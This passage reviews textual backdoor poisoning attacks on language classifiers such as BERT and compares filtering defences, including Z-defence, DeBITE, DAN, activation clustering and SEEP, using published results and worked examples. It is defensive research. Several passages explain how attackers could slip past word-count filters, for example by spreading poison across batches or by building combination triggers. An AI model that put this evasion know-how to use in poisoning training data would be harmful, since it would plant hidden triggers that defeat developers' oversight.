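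In experiments on small image datasets, weaker triggers were enough to backdoor networks that learn features, as the theory predicts. The theory still requires a somewhat stronger trigger as the poisoned share of the data falls, so it does not predict that a fixed number of poisoned examples will always be enough. It is also unclear what trigger strength would mean for a word. Still, the theory gives a reason to expect modern models to pick up rare patterns that a simpler classifier would miss.

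### What a growing dataset does to the score

A fixed number of poisoned examples becomes harder to pick out with a z-score filter as the dataset grows. Suppose an attacker plants a trigger in 250 examples that all have the target label, the labels are balanced (p0 = 0.5), and the trigger occurs nowhere else. The trigger's z-score is √250, or about 15.8, however many clean examples there are. Now suppose an ordinary word occurs in a tenth of all examples, and 55% of the examples containing it have the target label. Its z-score grows with the dataset and exceeds the trigger's once there are more than 250,000 examples.

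| Training examples | Poisoned share | Score of the trigger | Occurrences of the ordinary word | Score of the ordinary word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 15.8 | 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 15.8 | 10,000 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 15.8 | 100,000 | 31.6 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0025% | 15.8 | 1,000,000 | 100.0 |

The ordinary word's score passes the trigger's at 250,000 examples. By ten million, a defender who ranks words by score would find the trigger below many harmless words that correlate only mildly with a label. Real data can reach this point sooner, as the scores of harmless words in SNLI show.

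The Z-defence's cut-off, a score of at least about 18, can miss a trigger even in a small dataset. With two equally common labels, a trigger that always appears with the same label must occur in at least 324 examples to reach the cut-off if the standard deviation of the scores is 1, and in 1,296 if it is 2, so 250 examples are not enough. With four equally common labels, the numbers are 108 and 432. Many of the attacks above needed fewer examples than that, although they targeted different models and behaviours.

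A larger dataset can also hurt the attacker if the trigger isn't unique. Suppose the trigger appears in one of every 10,000 clean examples. A dataset of ten million then has 1,000 clean uses, split evenly between the labels. The trigger's score falls to 7.1, but only 60% of the examples that contain it have the target label, which probably makes it a weak trigger. An attacker who can poison only a few examples therefore has good reason to choose a string that doesn't appear in clean data.

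The label share of such a trigger stays at 100% at any dataset size, while the ordinary word's stays at 55%. A filter could therefore require both a score above about 5, to rule out chance, and a label share close to 100%. The constructed trigger meets both conditions in every row of the table. The ordinary word meets neither in the first row and only the score condition in the others. Genuine words that occur almost entirely with one label would also meet both conditions.

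Randomly sampling the data doesn't help, because it shrinks the scores of the trigger and the ordinary word by the same factor. Counting separately within each source, such as each website or contributor, could help if the poison came from one place. If all 250 poisoned examples were in a single batch of 10,000, the trigger would score 15.8 there and the ordinary word about 3. An attacker who spread the same examples over 100 batches would leave two or three in each, too few to stand out.

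## What happens when the trigger is not a fixed word or phrase?

A z-score filter works best when thousands of poisoned texts contain the same word, as in BadNet and InsertSent. Other attacks use a grammatical pattern, a changing set of synonyms or a writing style as the trigger, so the poisoned texts may share no single word. Counting words can still catch some of these texts, because rewriting many texts in the same way usually changes how often some words occur.

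### Why a sentence template leaves words behind

The template in the Syntactic attack begins with a subordinate clause. Qi and colleagues explain that SCPN, the paraphrasing program, fits a sentence to this template by adding a clause that opens with a subordinating conjunction. For example, it turns "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". English has a limited number of these conjunctions, and SCPN seems to favour "when" and "if". These words open the paraphrased reviews that He and colleagues print and the examples in *SEEP*, such as the tweet "if you're a conservatives, you're a clown!"

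The attacker did not choose "when" or "if" as a trigger, but both words now occur in a large number of texts that all have the target label. Z-TOKEN, the word filter, therefore finds most of the poison without any information about grammar. These are the results at a 20% poisoning rate, in percent, with the benign ASR as the floor:

| Dataset | Z-TOKEN FAR | Z-TREE FAR | Z-SEQ FAR | Z-TOKEN FRR | Z-TREE FRR | Z-SEQ FRR | ASR, no defence | ASR, Z-SEQ | Floor |
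|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 26.5 | 25.0 | 26.5 | 95.9 | 29.7 | 16.9 |
| OLID | 1.2 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 24.1 | 24.1 | 99.9 | 59.3 | 59.0 |
| AG News | 25.9 | 8.0 | 7.2 | 12.1 | 7.3 | 32.1 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 4.1 |
| QNLI | 0.5 | 10.6 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 10.0 | 10.2 | 99.1 | 19.1 | 3.9 |

On OLID, the filtered model does no worse than a clean one. On SST-2 and QNLI, the ASR remains 13 and 15 points above the floor, respectively. The SST-2 gap may be wider, because *SEEP* measured a floor of 10.1% for the same attack.

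Z-TOKEN misses a quarter of the poisoned examples on AG News, and He and colleagues do not explain why. Z-TREE, the filter based on parse-tree paths, catches 92% of the same examples, so most of the paraphrased news items have a recognisable grammatical structure. Z-TOKEN probably misses more of them because they open with a wider range of words. If some begin with "as" or "after", which are common in news writing, those words could score below the cut-off while the path through the subordinate clause still exceeds it.

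### Where parse-tree paths help

Against the Syntactic attack, Z-TREE misses less poison than Z-TOKEN on SST-2 and AG News but more on OLID and QNLI, so the results only partly support He and colleagues' description of it as specialising in this attack. On QNLI it misses 10.6% of the poison, enough to keep the attack success rate (ASR) at 87%. The words "when" and "if" may distinguish poisoned sentences better than ancestor paths, many of which also occur in clean sentences.

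In Z-SEQ, the word step that follows the tree step does surprisingly badly on AG News. It lowers the share of missed poison from 8.0% to 7.2%, but raises the share of clean items lost from 7.3% to 32.1%. Z-TOKEN on its own removed only 12.1% of the clean items, so the word step must have shortlisted words that Z-TOKEN did not shortlist on the full data. This could happen if Z-TREE removed the texts behind the most extreme scores. The standard deviation of the remaining scores would then fall, which would lower the cut-off enough for ordinary sports words such as "game" to exceed it.

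If the poisoning rate was really 20%, poison made up 2.1% of the data after Z-TREE and 2.6% after Z-SEQ, which adds a step. This difference did not affect the outcome, since the attack success rate was above 99% in both cases.

The Syntactic attack lowers the quality of both the training data and any text that the attacker later wants to get past the classifier. Getting an insult past a moderation system is pointless if it no longer reads as an insult. In *BITE*'s comparison of poisoned SST-2 reviews from three attacks, human raters gave the Syntactic reviews a score of 0.62 for keeping their original label, against 0.80 for reviews rewritten in a biblical style. On an automatic measure of naturalness, the Syntactic reviews scored 0.39 and the biblical ones 0.79. *BITE* suggests that the attack's assumptions are too strong, since many long or complicated sentences cannot be rewritten in the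 required structure.

### Synonyms that change from text to text

*Turn the Combination Lock* (Qi, Yao and colleagues, 2021) introduced LWS, an attack that replaces words with synonyms. In one example, "Almost gags on its own gore" becomes "Practically gags around its own gore". Another poisoned review might contain neither "practically" nor "around", so the attack leaves much less for a word filter to find.

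Each substitute must appear a minimum number of times to reach the cut-off. If a fifth of SST-2 is poisoned and 60% of the resulting set is negative, a word that occurs only in negative reviews needs 486 appearances to score 18, which is about the lowest value that the cut-off of 18 standard deviations can take. As an invented example, suppose each of the 13,470 poisoned reviews receives three substitutes, drawn evenly from 400 words, so that each word appears about 100 times. Its score is about 8 if no clean review contains it, and lower if some do, so the filter shortlists none of the 400.

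Real substitutes are less evenly spread than this, and the filter catches some poison. *SEEP* reports the results below for the Z-defence, which is probably Z-TOKEN. All figures are percentages. The share of poison left in the data is calculated assuming a poisoning rate of 20%.

| Dataset | Poison missed (FAR) | Clean data lost (FRR) | Poison in the filtered data | ASR, no defence | ASR, Z-defence | Floor |
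|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 81.5 | 13.6 | 19.1 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 22.4 |
| OLID | 45.7 | 1.1 | 10.4 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 49.6 |
| AG News | 35.7 | 20.1 | 10.0 | 99.2 | 98.9 | 1.3 |
| QNLI | 24.3 | 18.6 | 6.9 | 99.2 | 98.5 | 13.4 |

On SST-2 the filter removes 18.5% of the poisoned reviews and 13.6% of the clean ones, so the poisoned share of the data barely changes. On QNLI it removes three quarters of the poison, but this does not help either. In the same paper, LWS reached an ASR of 95.1% on QNLI with 1% of the data poisoned. Even if the filter had removed about 97% of the poison, which would have left 1% of the filtered data poisoned, the backdoor would probably still have worked.

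Text length may explain why the miss rate differs so much between datasets. The filter deletes any example that contains even one shortlisted word. A longer text has more words for the attacker's program to replace, which gives the filter more chances to find a shortlisted one. The miss rate falls from SST-2, which consists largely of short phrases, to OLID's tweets (25 words on average) and then to AG News (38 words). It is lowest on QNLI, where each example contains both a question and a sentence.

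Some substitutions are also much cruder than synonyms. In *SEEP*'s OLID example, "You're a clown" becomes "Shi're a performer", and "URL", the placeholder for a web link, becomes "platinumRL". No ordinary tweet contains "platinumRL". If the program often makes this replacement, counting would detect it as easily as "tq", which might account for part of the 54% of the OLID poison that the filter caught. With cleaner substitutions, the attack would be harder to detect by counting than these results suggest.

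Qi and colleagues compared LWS with a simpler attack that replaces each word with its rarest available synonym. The simpler attack reached an ASR of only 27% to 71%, depending on the dataset and model, while LWS reached at least 97% in every case. But training the program took 6 to 8 hours on four graphics cards, and the clean accuracy of BERT-base on SST-2 fell from 90.3% to 88.6%. A developer might notice this loss if they had a clean model for comparison.

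*Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) argues that LWS is also limited to attacking models that have already been trained, because it freezes the word-embedding layer, which converts words into numbers. The *SEEP* experiments weaken this objection, because He and colleagues fine-tuned BERT in the usual way on texts that LWS had altered and the ASR was still between 94% and 99%. The 2023 paper's own defence, which looks for words that contribute unusually much to a prediction, lowered the ASR of LWS on SST-2 by only 2.7 points. The paper suggests this may be because synonyms fit their context.

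### Ordinary words that lean a little further

BITE, a clean-label attack, strengthens the slight correlations that many ordinary words already have with a label, and uses these words together as the trigger. The paper's example list of trigger words begins with "just", "really", "and", "even" and "film". In its example of a triggered text, "I don't like this movie" becomes "I just really don't like this film".

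A defender who reads the poisoned training data sees fluent sentences with correct labels and no repeated phrase, and the word counts do not look alarming. Suppose "just" occurs in 400 reviews of a balanced training set, 55% of them with the target label, which gives it a z-score of 2.0. If an attacker adds it to 50 more reviews that already have the target label, the share rises to 60% and the score to 4.2. "Awful" scored 16 in the earlier invented example without any poisoning. A defender who ranked words by score would find "just" below many words that describe a film's quality.

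At a poisoning rate of 1%, which is 69 reviews in the 6,920-review version of SST-2, *BITE* reports an ASR of 62.8% for its attack. Under the same clean-label conditions, the Syntactic attack reached 30.9% and the biblical-style attack 17.0%. BITE's advantage over Syntactic varies between datasets. On tweets labelled by emotion, BITE reached 47.6% and Syntactic 33.2%, but on a hate-speech dataset the two were nearly equal, at 79.1% and 78.3%. All these figures include the benign ASR.

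The Z-defence's cut-off would almost certainly miss the words in this SST-2 attack. Even a word that occurs only with the target label must occur at least 324 times to reach the cut-off, and the attacker altered only 69 reviews. Any filter would need a much lower cut-off to find these words, and would then shortlist many harmless words too.

This requires the attacker to know the word counts of the whole training set, including other people's contributions. When the attacker knew only the examples they were adding, the ASR on SST-2 fell from 62.8% to 32.3%, about the same as for the Syntactic attack. Word counts from a public dataset for the same task might recover part of that loss. *BITE* also acknowledges that a developer who inspects the distribution of words in the data may notice the attack.

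### Deleting the words instead of the examples

DeBITE, the defence in the same paper, uses a cut-off low enough to catch such words. For each word, the defender calculates the z-score for every label and keeps the highest, then deletes from the training texts every word whose highest score is above 3. The researchers chose 3 based on how much clean accuracy they were willing to lose.

They tested DeBITE on SST-2 with 5% of the reviews poisoned, or 346, and correct labels throughout. The figures are percentages.

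| Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, DeBITE | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, DeBITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BITE | 66.2 | 56.7 | 91.7 | 90.8 |
| Syntactic | 49.9 | 33.9 | 91.2 | 90.4 |
| Style | 31.5 | 27.9 | 91.6 | 90.6 |

DeBITE works best against the Syntactic attack, probably because words such as "when" and "if" score far above 3. With DeBITE, the attack's ASR is 33.9%, close to the 30.9% it achieved with a fifth as much poison. Against BITE, DeBITE lowers the ASR by less than ten points, and the attack still succeeds more than half the time. The researchers call for better methods.

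The modest result against BITE makes sense because a word with a score of 2.8 remains in the training texts, and a triggered text can contain several such words. Each one is weak evidence for the target label, but a classifier combines the evidence from all the words in a text. Lowering the cut-off further would delete more of these words, but also more of the vocabulary that a sentiment classifier needs. DeBITE already deletes words like "bad", which scores about 10 if it occurs in 200 reviews and 85% of them are negative. Clean accuracy falls by only about a point, presumably because reviews contain other clues to their sentiment.

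The StyleBkd attack creates style triggers by using a program called STRAP to rewrite texts in the manner of the Bible or poetry. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* reports an ASR above 90% for the attack, compared with 31.5% in the DeBITE experiment. That experiment's clean-label condition and low poisoning rate probably account for much of the difference.

The model may learn more than a few old-fashioned words from these texts. DeBITE would delete a word such as "unto", with a score above 3, if it occurred in as few as about ten poisoned reviews and nowhere else. Yet DeBITE lowered the ASR by only 3.6 points. Ordinary errors cannot explain all of the remaining 27.9%, because the same attack at a 1% poisoning rate had an ASR of only 17.0%. Word order, rhythm and other signs of the style might have survived the deletion, as might archaic words that scored below the cut-off.

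This is the only test in these papers of counting against a style trigger, and it uses one dataset. He and colleagues list style triggers as a limitation of their 2023 work. They tried to reproduce a style-based attack called Kallima, but found no public code and got no reply from its creators.

### Combinations of innocent words

An attacker can also use a combination of words as the trigger, so that the backdoor activates only when two or more particular words occur in the same text. The 2023 survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* lists combination triggers as a separate category, alongside word replacement. It describes a version by Yang and colleagues that modifies a model's word embeddings, so the attacker needs access to the model as well as the data.

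If the attacker only poisoned the data, a count of single words would miss a two-word trigger like the one in this invented example. A set of 10,000 reviews is half negative after poisoning. "Honest" and "weekend" each occur in 1,000 clean reviews, split evenly between the labels, but only 10 clean reviews contain both. The attacker adds both words to 100 reviews, all labeled negative. Each word then scores 3.0, which is unremarkable among thousands of words, but the pair occurs in 110 reviews, 105 of them negative, and scores 9.5.

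The attacker could reduce the scores of the single words to zero by also adding "honest" to 100 positive reviews and "weekend" to another 100. The pair would keep its score. These extra reviews would teach the model that neither word alone predicts the label, so ordinary texts that contain one of them would not set off the backdoor. But the attacker would have to alter three times as many reviews, and the attack depends on nobody noticing them.

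A defender could score every combination of words, not just the adjacent pairs that He and colleagues tried, but the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of words in each. The table uses the 28,000-word vocabulary that Gardner and colleagues tested in SNLI. The last column gives the number of times a combination must occur, always with the target label, to pass a Bonferroni-corrected test at the 0.01 level. It assumes two balanced labels and uses exact binomial probabilities.

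| Words in the combination | Possible combinations | Combinations in a text of 20 different words | Occurrences needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28,000 | 20 | 22 |
| 2 | 392 million | 190 | 36 |
| 3 | 3.7 trillion | 1,140 | 49 |
| 4 | 26 quadrillion | 4,845 | 62 |

The test needs 49 occurrences to detect a three-word trigger, compared with 22 for a single word, so it would still catch many attacks. A defender can also skip combinations that never occur. This makes counting pairs manageable, since 100,000 texts of 20 different words each contain at most 19 million pairs. The same texts could contain up to 485 million four-word combinations, and the number grows quickly with text length. A single text of 100 different words contains 3.9 million of them.

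The defender would also find too many combinations, which is the harder problem. Pairs such as "waste" and "time" are genuine signs of a bad review, and many others would be flagged because one of their words already correlates with a label. Deleting every example that contains such a pair could remove most of the dataset. A defender could instead look for combinations that score much higher than their separate words would predict. This would find "honest" with "weekend", but also genuine expressions like "not" with "bad", whose meaning depends on both words.

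Scoring pairs might not help against LWS either. If each substitute appears in only a small share of the poisoned texts, any particular pair of substitutes appears in even fewer. Scoring pairs works when the attacker repeats the same combination, which LWS does not have to do.

The triggerless attack of Gan and colleagues removes even this possibility, because its poisoned sentences need not share any words. Gan and colleagues chose and altered those sentences using a BERT model that they had fine-tuned on the original training data, so the attacker needs that data or something like it. Each attack targets one sentence, so the attacker must also prepare new poison for each additional target sentence before the developer trains the model.

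## How does it compare with filters that rely on a trained model?

Counting words misses much of the LWS poison because the substituted words change from text to text. A model trained on that poison still learns to give triggered texts the target label, so something inside the model must respond to the trigger in its varying forms. Most alternatives to the Z-defence look for this response. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, examines how it processes each training text, deletes the examples that look unusual and trains a new model on the rest.

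### Two groups under one label

BERT-base converts a text into a list of 768 numbers, called its representation, and recomputes the list at each of 12 layers. The classifier uses the last layer's list to choose a label.

Activation clustering, from *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), relies on the idea that a model can give two texts the same label for different reasons. The model labels an ordinary complaint negative because of what it complains about, but labels a poisoned review negative because it detects "tq" alongside the praise. Its representations of the reviews labelled negative should therefore form two groups.

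To find poisoned examples, the defender trains a model on the untrusted data, collects the last-layer representations, separates them by label and reduces them to a few dimensions. The k-means algorithm then splits each label's examples into two clusters. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that k-means returns two clusters whether or not there is any poison, so the defender also has to decide whether the split indicates poisoning.

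One way to check for poison is the silhouette score, which is high when points lie much closer to their own cluster than to the other. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested the score on images, using backdoors that arise in ordinary training without an attacker. Many sets of clean images scored higher than sets that contained backdoor examples. Planted backdoors may separate better, but a high score does not prove that data is poisoned.

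Spectral signatures, which He and colleagues list as "PCA", look for a direction instead of a cluster. For each label, the defender subtracts the average representation h̄ from every representation h and finds v, the direction along which the results vary most. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), which uses the method when several parties train a model together, gives the score of example j as:

s_j = (h_j − h̄) · v

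The spectral signatures method flags examples with extreme scores as suspects. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) introduced it for images, arguing that training tends to amplify a backdoor's signal inside a network because the trigger alone predicts the label so well. The method is still used on other kinds of data, such as program code in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025).

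Whether the direction v points toward the poisoned examples depends on how much variance they add. If they make up a share ε of the examples with one label, and their average representation is a distance d from the clean average, the gap adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance along the line between the two averages. After dirty-label poisoning of a fifth of SST-2, a third of the negative reviews are poisoned, so the gap adds 0.22d². If only 1% of them were poisoned, it would add 0.0099d², and the averages would have to be nearly five times as far apart to add as much variance. Otherwise, v may follow an ordinary difference between reviews, such as length.

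### How the two methods do on text

He and colleagues tested both in 2023, with a fifth of the data poisoned. Spectral signatures did no better than deleting examples at random. On QNLI under BadNet, the method removed 38.0% of the clean examples and 38.0% of the poisoned ones. The two percentages were within about two points of each other in all twelve combinations of dataset and attack, and the average attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 98% on every dataset. He and colleagues do not explain this result, but the direction of greatest variation in these representations was apparently unrelated to the trigger.

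Activation clustering was less consistent. On QNLI it caught all the BadNet poison and removed only 3.6% of the clean data. On OLID it missed all the BadNet poison and removed 39.2% of the clean tweets, which is much worse than removing tweets at random. K-means plausibly split the tweets by something other than whether they were poisoned, with all the poison in the cluster that the filter kept.

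According to *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023), CUBE (2022) also clusters the training examples by their representations and then removes the outliers. He and colleagues did not include CUBE in either of their comparisons, so its results here come from other experiments.

### Distance from text known to be clean

DAN replaces the search for groups with a reference point. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, designed it for someone who has downloaded a finished model, has a small set of clean validation texts, and wants to screen the texts that users submit. It works as follows:

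1. Run the clean validation texts through the model and record their representations at every layer.
2. At each layer, compute the average representation for each label and the usual spread around those averages.
3. For a new text, measure its distance from the nearest average at each layer, in a way that counts a deviation for less in directions where clean texts vary a lot (the Mahalanobis distance).
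4. Standardise the distances so that layers are comparable, using a fifth of the clean texts held back for this purpose.
5. Take the largest of the standardised distances as the text's score.

DAN uses all the layers because the best one depends on the attack. Chen and colleagues measured how often a random clean text lies closer to the clean data than a random poisoned text does, where 50% is chance. On SST-2, with an inserted sentence as the trigger, this happened 99.9% of the time at layer 10 and 75.2% at layer 12. With RIPPLES, a rare-word attack that also alters the model, it happened 99.2% of the time at layer 6 and 51.8% at layer 12. A filter that uses only the last layer, as activation clustering does, can miss a separation that is clear a few layers earlier.

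In those experiments, with the threshold set to reject 5% of clean validation texts, DAN missed an average of 0.5% of the triggered SST-2 reviews, against 9.3% for the next best method. But all six attacks inserted rare words or sentences, and the task was to screen test inputs rather than training data. He et al. adapted DAN to filter training data by ranking the training examples by score and deleting the highest-scoring ones.

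DAN worked well for many attacks, but it failed badly on SST-2 under the Syntactic attack. In a 2023 test, it deleted 45.0% of the clean reviews and only 19.1% of the poisoned ones. It generally scored the poisoned reviews as less suspicious than the clean ones, which means the paraphrased reviews generally lay closer to the clean averages than real reviews did.

### Words that move the model

Backdoor keyword identification (BKI) is the filter most similar to Z-TOKEN, because it also looks for suspicious words. *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (Chen and Dai, 2020) introduces it for LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time and updates an internal state after each.

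The defender trains an LSTM on the suspect data and gives every word in every text two scores. The first is how much the network's internal state changes when it reads the word, measured by the largest change in any single number. The second is how much the final state changes when the text is modified. The highest-scoring words in each text are its keywords. The defender then builds a table of keywords and labels, recording how often each keyword occurs and its average score. A backdoor keyword should be frequent, occur with a single label and have a high average score, since the trigger strongly affects the model wherever it appears. The defender uses a sorting rule to pick the most likely backdoor keyword, then deletes every text that has it as a keyword.

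The Z-score uses only the first two of these signs, frequency and label. BKI adds the word's effect on the model, which in principle lets it ignore a word like "movie" that occurs often with one label without influencing predictions. Chen and Dai report that it removed at least 91% of the poison on four datasets, and it needs no clean data. But it assumes a single backdoor, so it would handle BadNet's five strings poorly. "Tq" occurs in about 45% of the poisoned SST-2 reviews, so deleting the texts containing it would leave more than half the poison.

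### SEEP: start with the easiest examples and spread outwards

A year after the Z-defence, He and colleagues published SEEP, short for "seed and propagation". It builds on the observation that models become overconfident on poisoned examples. A trigger is a simple, reliable clue, so the model quickly learns to give the target label a probability close to 1.

*Finding the seeds.* The defender fine-tunes BERT on the suspect data for three epochs (passes over the data). After each epoch e, the defender records the probability p_e that the model gives to each example's own label. The score is the average over the E epochs of:

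1 / (1 − p_e)

The formula magnifies differences between probabilities near 1. In an invented example, a clean review has probabilities of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.995 in the three epochs, and a poisoned one has 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9995. Their average probabilities are 0.978 and 0.996, which are hard to tell apart among thousands of examples, but their SEEP scores are 107 and 1,033.

The 1% of examples with the highest scores, about 670 in SST-2, become the seeds. In a preliminary test with BadNet on SST-2, the top 5% were typically all poisoned. He et al. chose 1% to be cautious, because they planned to test poisoning rates as low as 1%. If fewer than 1% of the examples are poisoned, some of the seeds must be clean.

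SEEP then spreads the flags from the seeds to nearby examples, using each example's representation from the model's last layer after the final epoch. For every example flagged so far, it flags the five nearest unflagged examples, then repeats. In the first round, 670 seeds can add at most about 3,350 examples, and usually add fewer because neighbouring seeds share neighbours.

To decide when to stop, SEEP first estimates how densely the seeds fill each part of the space by placing a small bell curve on every seed and summing the curves (kernel density estimation). After each round, it computes the average density at the newly flagged examples. When that falls below 10⁻⁸, the search has presumably left the poisoned region, and SEEP stops. The published algorithm still deletes the batch that triggers the stop. The description must be missing some detail, because with the default settings that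 He and colleagues cite, the density in 768 dimensions can never exceed about 10⁻³⁰⁷. Their code presumably reduces the number of dimensions first.

Each part of SEEP matters when the trigger is subtle. With the plain average of p in place of 1/(1 − p), SEEP discarded 46.3% of the clean SST-2 reviews under LWS and 87.9% of the clean QNLI examples, because a few clean seeds pulled in their clean neighbours. The published version discarded 5.7% and 0.5%. Without the spreading step, deleting the same number of examples by confidence alone left the LWS attack on SST-2 with a success rate of 95.6%, compared with 29.4% for the full method. Replacing the full method's density estimate with another common one, a Gaussian mixture, raised the rate from 29.4% to 51.0%. For InsertSent, neither removing the spreading step nor using a Gaussian mixture raised the attack success rate by as much as two points.

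### SEEP, the Z-defence and the others side by side

In 2024, He and colleagues compared SEEP with the Z-defence, activation clustering ("Clustering") and DAN on four attacks with 20% poisoning. The table gives averages over the attacks, in percent.

| Dataset | FAR: Clustering | FAR: DAN | FAR: Z-defence | FAR: SEEP | FRR: Clustering | FRR: DAN | FRR: Z-defence | FRR: SEEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
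| SST-2 | 52.7 | 48.5 | 20.7 | 2.4 | 11.0 | 14.1 | 16.2 | 3.0 |
| OLID | 59.1 | 9.5 | 11.7 | 1.7 | 20.6 | 7.9 | 1.5 | 5.9 |
| AG News | 99.9 | 0.5 | 11.3 | 0.3 | 32.5 | 13.4 | 9.1 | 13.4 |
| QNLI | 52.4 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 1.0 | 5.4 | 0.4 |

These are the average attack success rates after retraining. The floor is the average benign ASR.

| Dataset | No defence | Clustering | DAN | Z-defence | SEEP | Floor |
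|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 98.4 | 36.6 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| OLID | 98.5 | 96.9 | 77.5 | 55.6 | 50.4 | 43.2 |
| AG News | 99.7 | 99.7 | 25.2 | 49.9 | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| QNLI | 99.6 | 99.6 | 30.2 | 31.9 | 9.3 | 6.6 |

SEEP has the lowest average on every dataset. (Its four QNLI results average 9.8%, so the published 9.3% is probably an error.) Much of its lead over the Z-defence comes from LWS, which word counting hardly affects. Without LWS, the Z-defence and SEEP average 42.6% and 41.5% on OLID, and 9.7% and 7.9% on QNLI. The gap remains large on AG News, at 33.6% against 3.6%, because of the Syntactic attack. On SST-2 it is 16.6% against 6.6%, though the word filter He and colleagues used here does worse against the Syntactic attack than their recommended Z-SEQ. Against BadNet and InsertSent, the two methods are always within about three points of each other, and word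 counting is far simpler.

The poison that SEEP misses also seems less harmful. On SST-2 it missed 9.5% of the LWS reviews, or about 1,280, which made up 2.4% of the filtered data. Without a defence, poisoning 1% of the data with LWS gave an ASR of 83.9%, but the model trained on SEEP's filtered data had an ASR of only 29.4%, against a floor of 22.4%. SEEP presumably misses the reviews in which the first model barely detected the trigger, so the next model learns little from them. The results on OLID are less encouraging, as about 150 LWS tweets survived the filter and the ASR was 76.9%, against a floor of 49.6%.

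Training on the filtered data also protected models not used in the filtering. Under LWS, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, which are many times larger than BERT, had ASRs of 18.3% and 16.8% on SST-2 and 7.7% and 8.5% on QNLI. SEEP also kept its advantage over DAN against LWS on SST-2 at poisoning rates down to 1%.

### The same filter, 9.4% one year and 100% the next

DAN and Clustering have very different results in the 2023 and 2024 comparisons, although the datasets and attacks are the same. The table shows some of the largest changes, in percent. "Budget" is the share of the training set that the competing method (Z-SEQ in 2023, SEEP in 2024) deleted.

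| Filter and test | Budget 2023 | Clean lost 2023 | Poison missed 2023 | ASR 2023 | Budget 2024 | Clean lost 2024 | Poison missed 2024 | ASR 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN, SST-2 BadNet | 33.5 | 16.1 | 0.2 | 9.4 | 20.4 | 3.6 | 13.1 | 100.0 |
| DAN, SST-2 InsertSent | 35.1 | 19.0 | 0.1 | 3.8 | 20.0 | 3.1 | 12.3 | 100.0 |
| DAN, QNLI Syntactic | 24.6 | 10.6 | 2.4 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 3.3 | 11.9 | 91.0 |
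| Clustering, QNLI BadNet | 35.0 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 6.4 | 19.3 | 5.5 | 39.8 | 100.0 |
| Clustering, SST-2 Syntactic | 39.8 | 6.2 | 0.7 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 6.7 | 31.9 | 96.2 |

DAN ranks examples, and someone has to decide how many of the top-ranked ones to delete. In both papers, He and colleagues made the baselines delete as many examples as their own method did, and described this as fair. In 2023 their method was Z-SEQ, which deletes a lot of clean data, so DAN deleted about 22,600 SST-2 reviews under BadNet, including nearly all of the 13,470 poisoned ones. In 2024 it was SEEP, which deleted only about 13,700 reviews.

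SEEP's deletion budget exceeds the number of poisoned reviews by fewer than 300. Once DAN has used up those spare deletions, each additional clean review it deletes leaves a poisoned one in the data. DAN deleted about 1,900 clean reviews, or 3.6% of them, and left about 1,800 poisoned ones. It may have ranked the reviews just as well as in 2023. Using this budget tests whether a filter can find the poison without mistakes, and only SEEP chose how many reviews to delete.

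A defender would not have either budget. In 2024, He and colleagues justified matching by noting that Clustering and DAN need to know the number of clean examples, which is unrealistic. Chen and colleagues had already described another way to set DAN's cut-off, by rejecting 5% of the clean validation texts, but neither comparison used it. For SST-2 under BadNet, a 5% loss of clean data lies between the two results in the table, so DAN would probably miss between 0.2% and 13.1% of the poison. The rule might need adjusting, because distances for training texts may differ from those for validation texts. A curve of poison missed against clean data lost would show how DAN performs at every cut-off.

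The smaller deletion budget in 2024 doesn't explain all the differences from the 2023 results. If a filter ranks examples in the same order, deleting fewer of them can't lose more clean data. But on QNLI under BadNet, Clustering lost more clean data in 2024 (5.5%, against 3.6% in 2023) and caught much less poison. Its clusters must have changed between experiments, perhaps because the model or the k-means starting points were different. The reported rates also imply that Clustering deleted about 22% of the QNLI data in 2023, not the 35% that matching should have produced. DAN's results fit the budget explanation on SST-2 and QNLI but not on AG News, where it missed less BadNet poison with the smaller budget.

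Which labels a filter deletes examples from can matter as much as how many it deletes. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) tested SPECTRE, a later relative of spectral signatures, on images. When they let it delete 2,728 images from anywhere in the dataset, 2,372 of them came from outside the class that held nearly all the poison, and it caught 23% of the poison. Deleting the same number from that class alone would have caught 80.5%.

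*BackdoorBench* (2024), which puts 16 attacks and 27 defences into one codebase, attributes unfair comparisons and even false conclusions to the field's varied settings. Each of the text filter comparisons above comes from a team presenting its own method.

### Why correct labels hide poison from a model

All the attacks in these tests by He and colleagues change labels, and the representation filters depend on changed labels more than counting does. *BITE* also tested CUBE and BKI in its clean-label test of DeBITE, the word-deleting defence. The table gives the ASRs on SST-2 in percent, with 5% of the reviews poisoned.

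| Attack | No defence | CUBE | BKI | DeBITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 31.5 | 31.5 | 27.8 | 27.9 |
| Syntactic | 49.9 | 49.9 | 48.4 | 33.9 |
| BITE | 66.2 | 66.2 | 65.3 | 56.7 |

CUBE had no effect. Clean accuracy was also identical with and without it, which suggests that it found no outliers to delete. *BITE* notes that CUBE does detect mislabelled poisoned examples, and suggests that poisoned examples stand out in a model's representations only when their labels are wrong.

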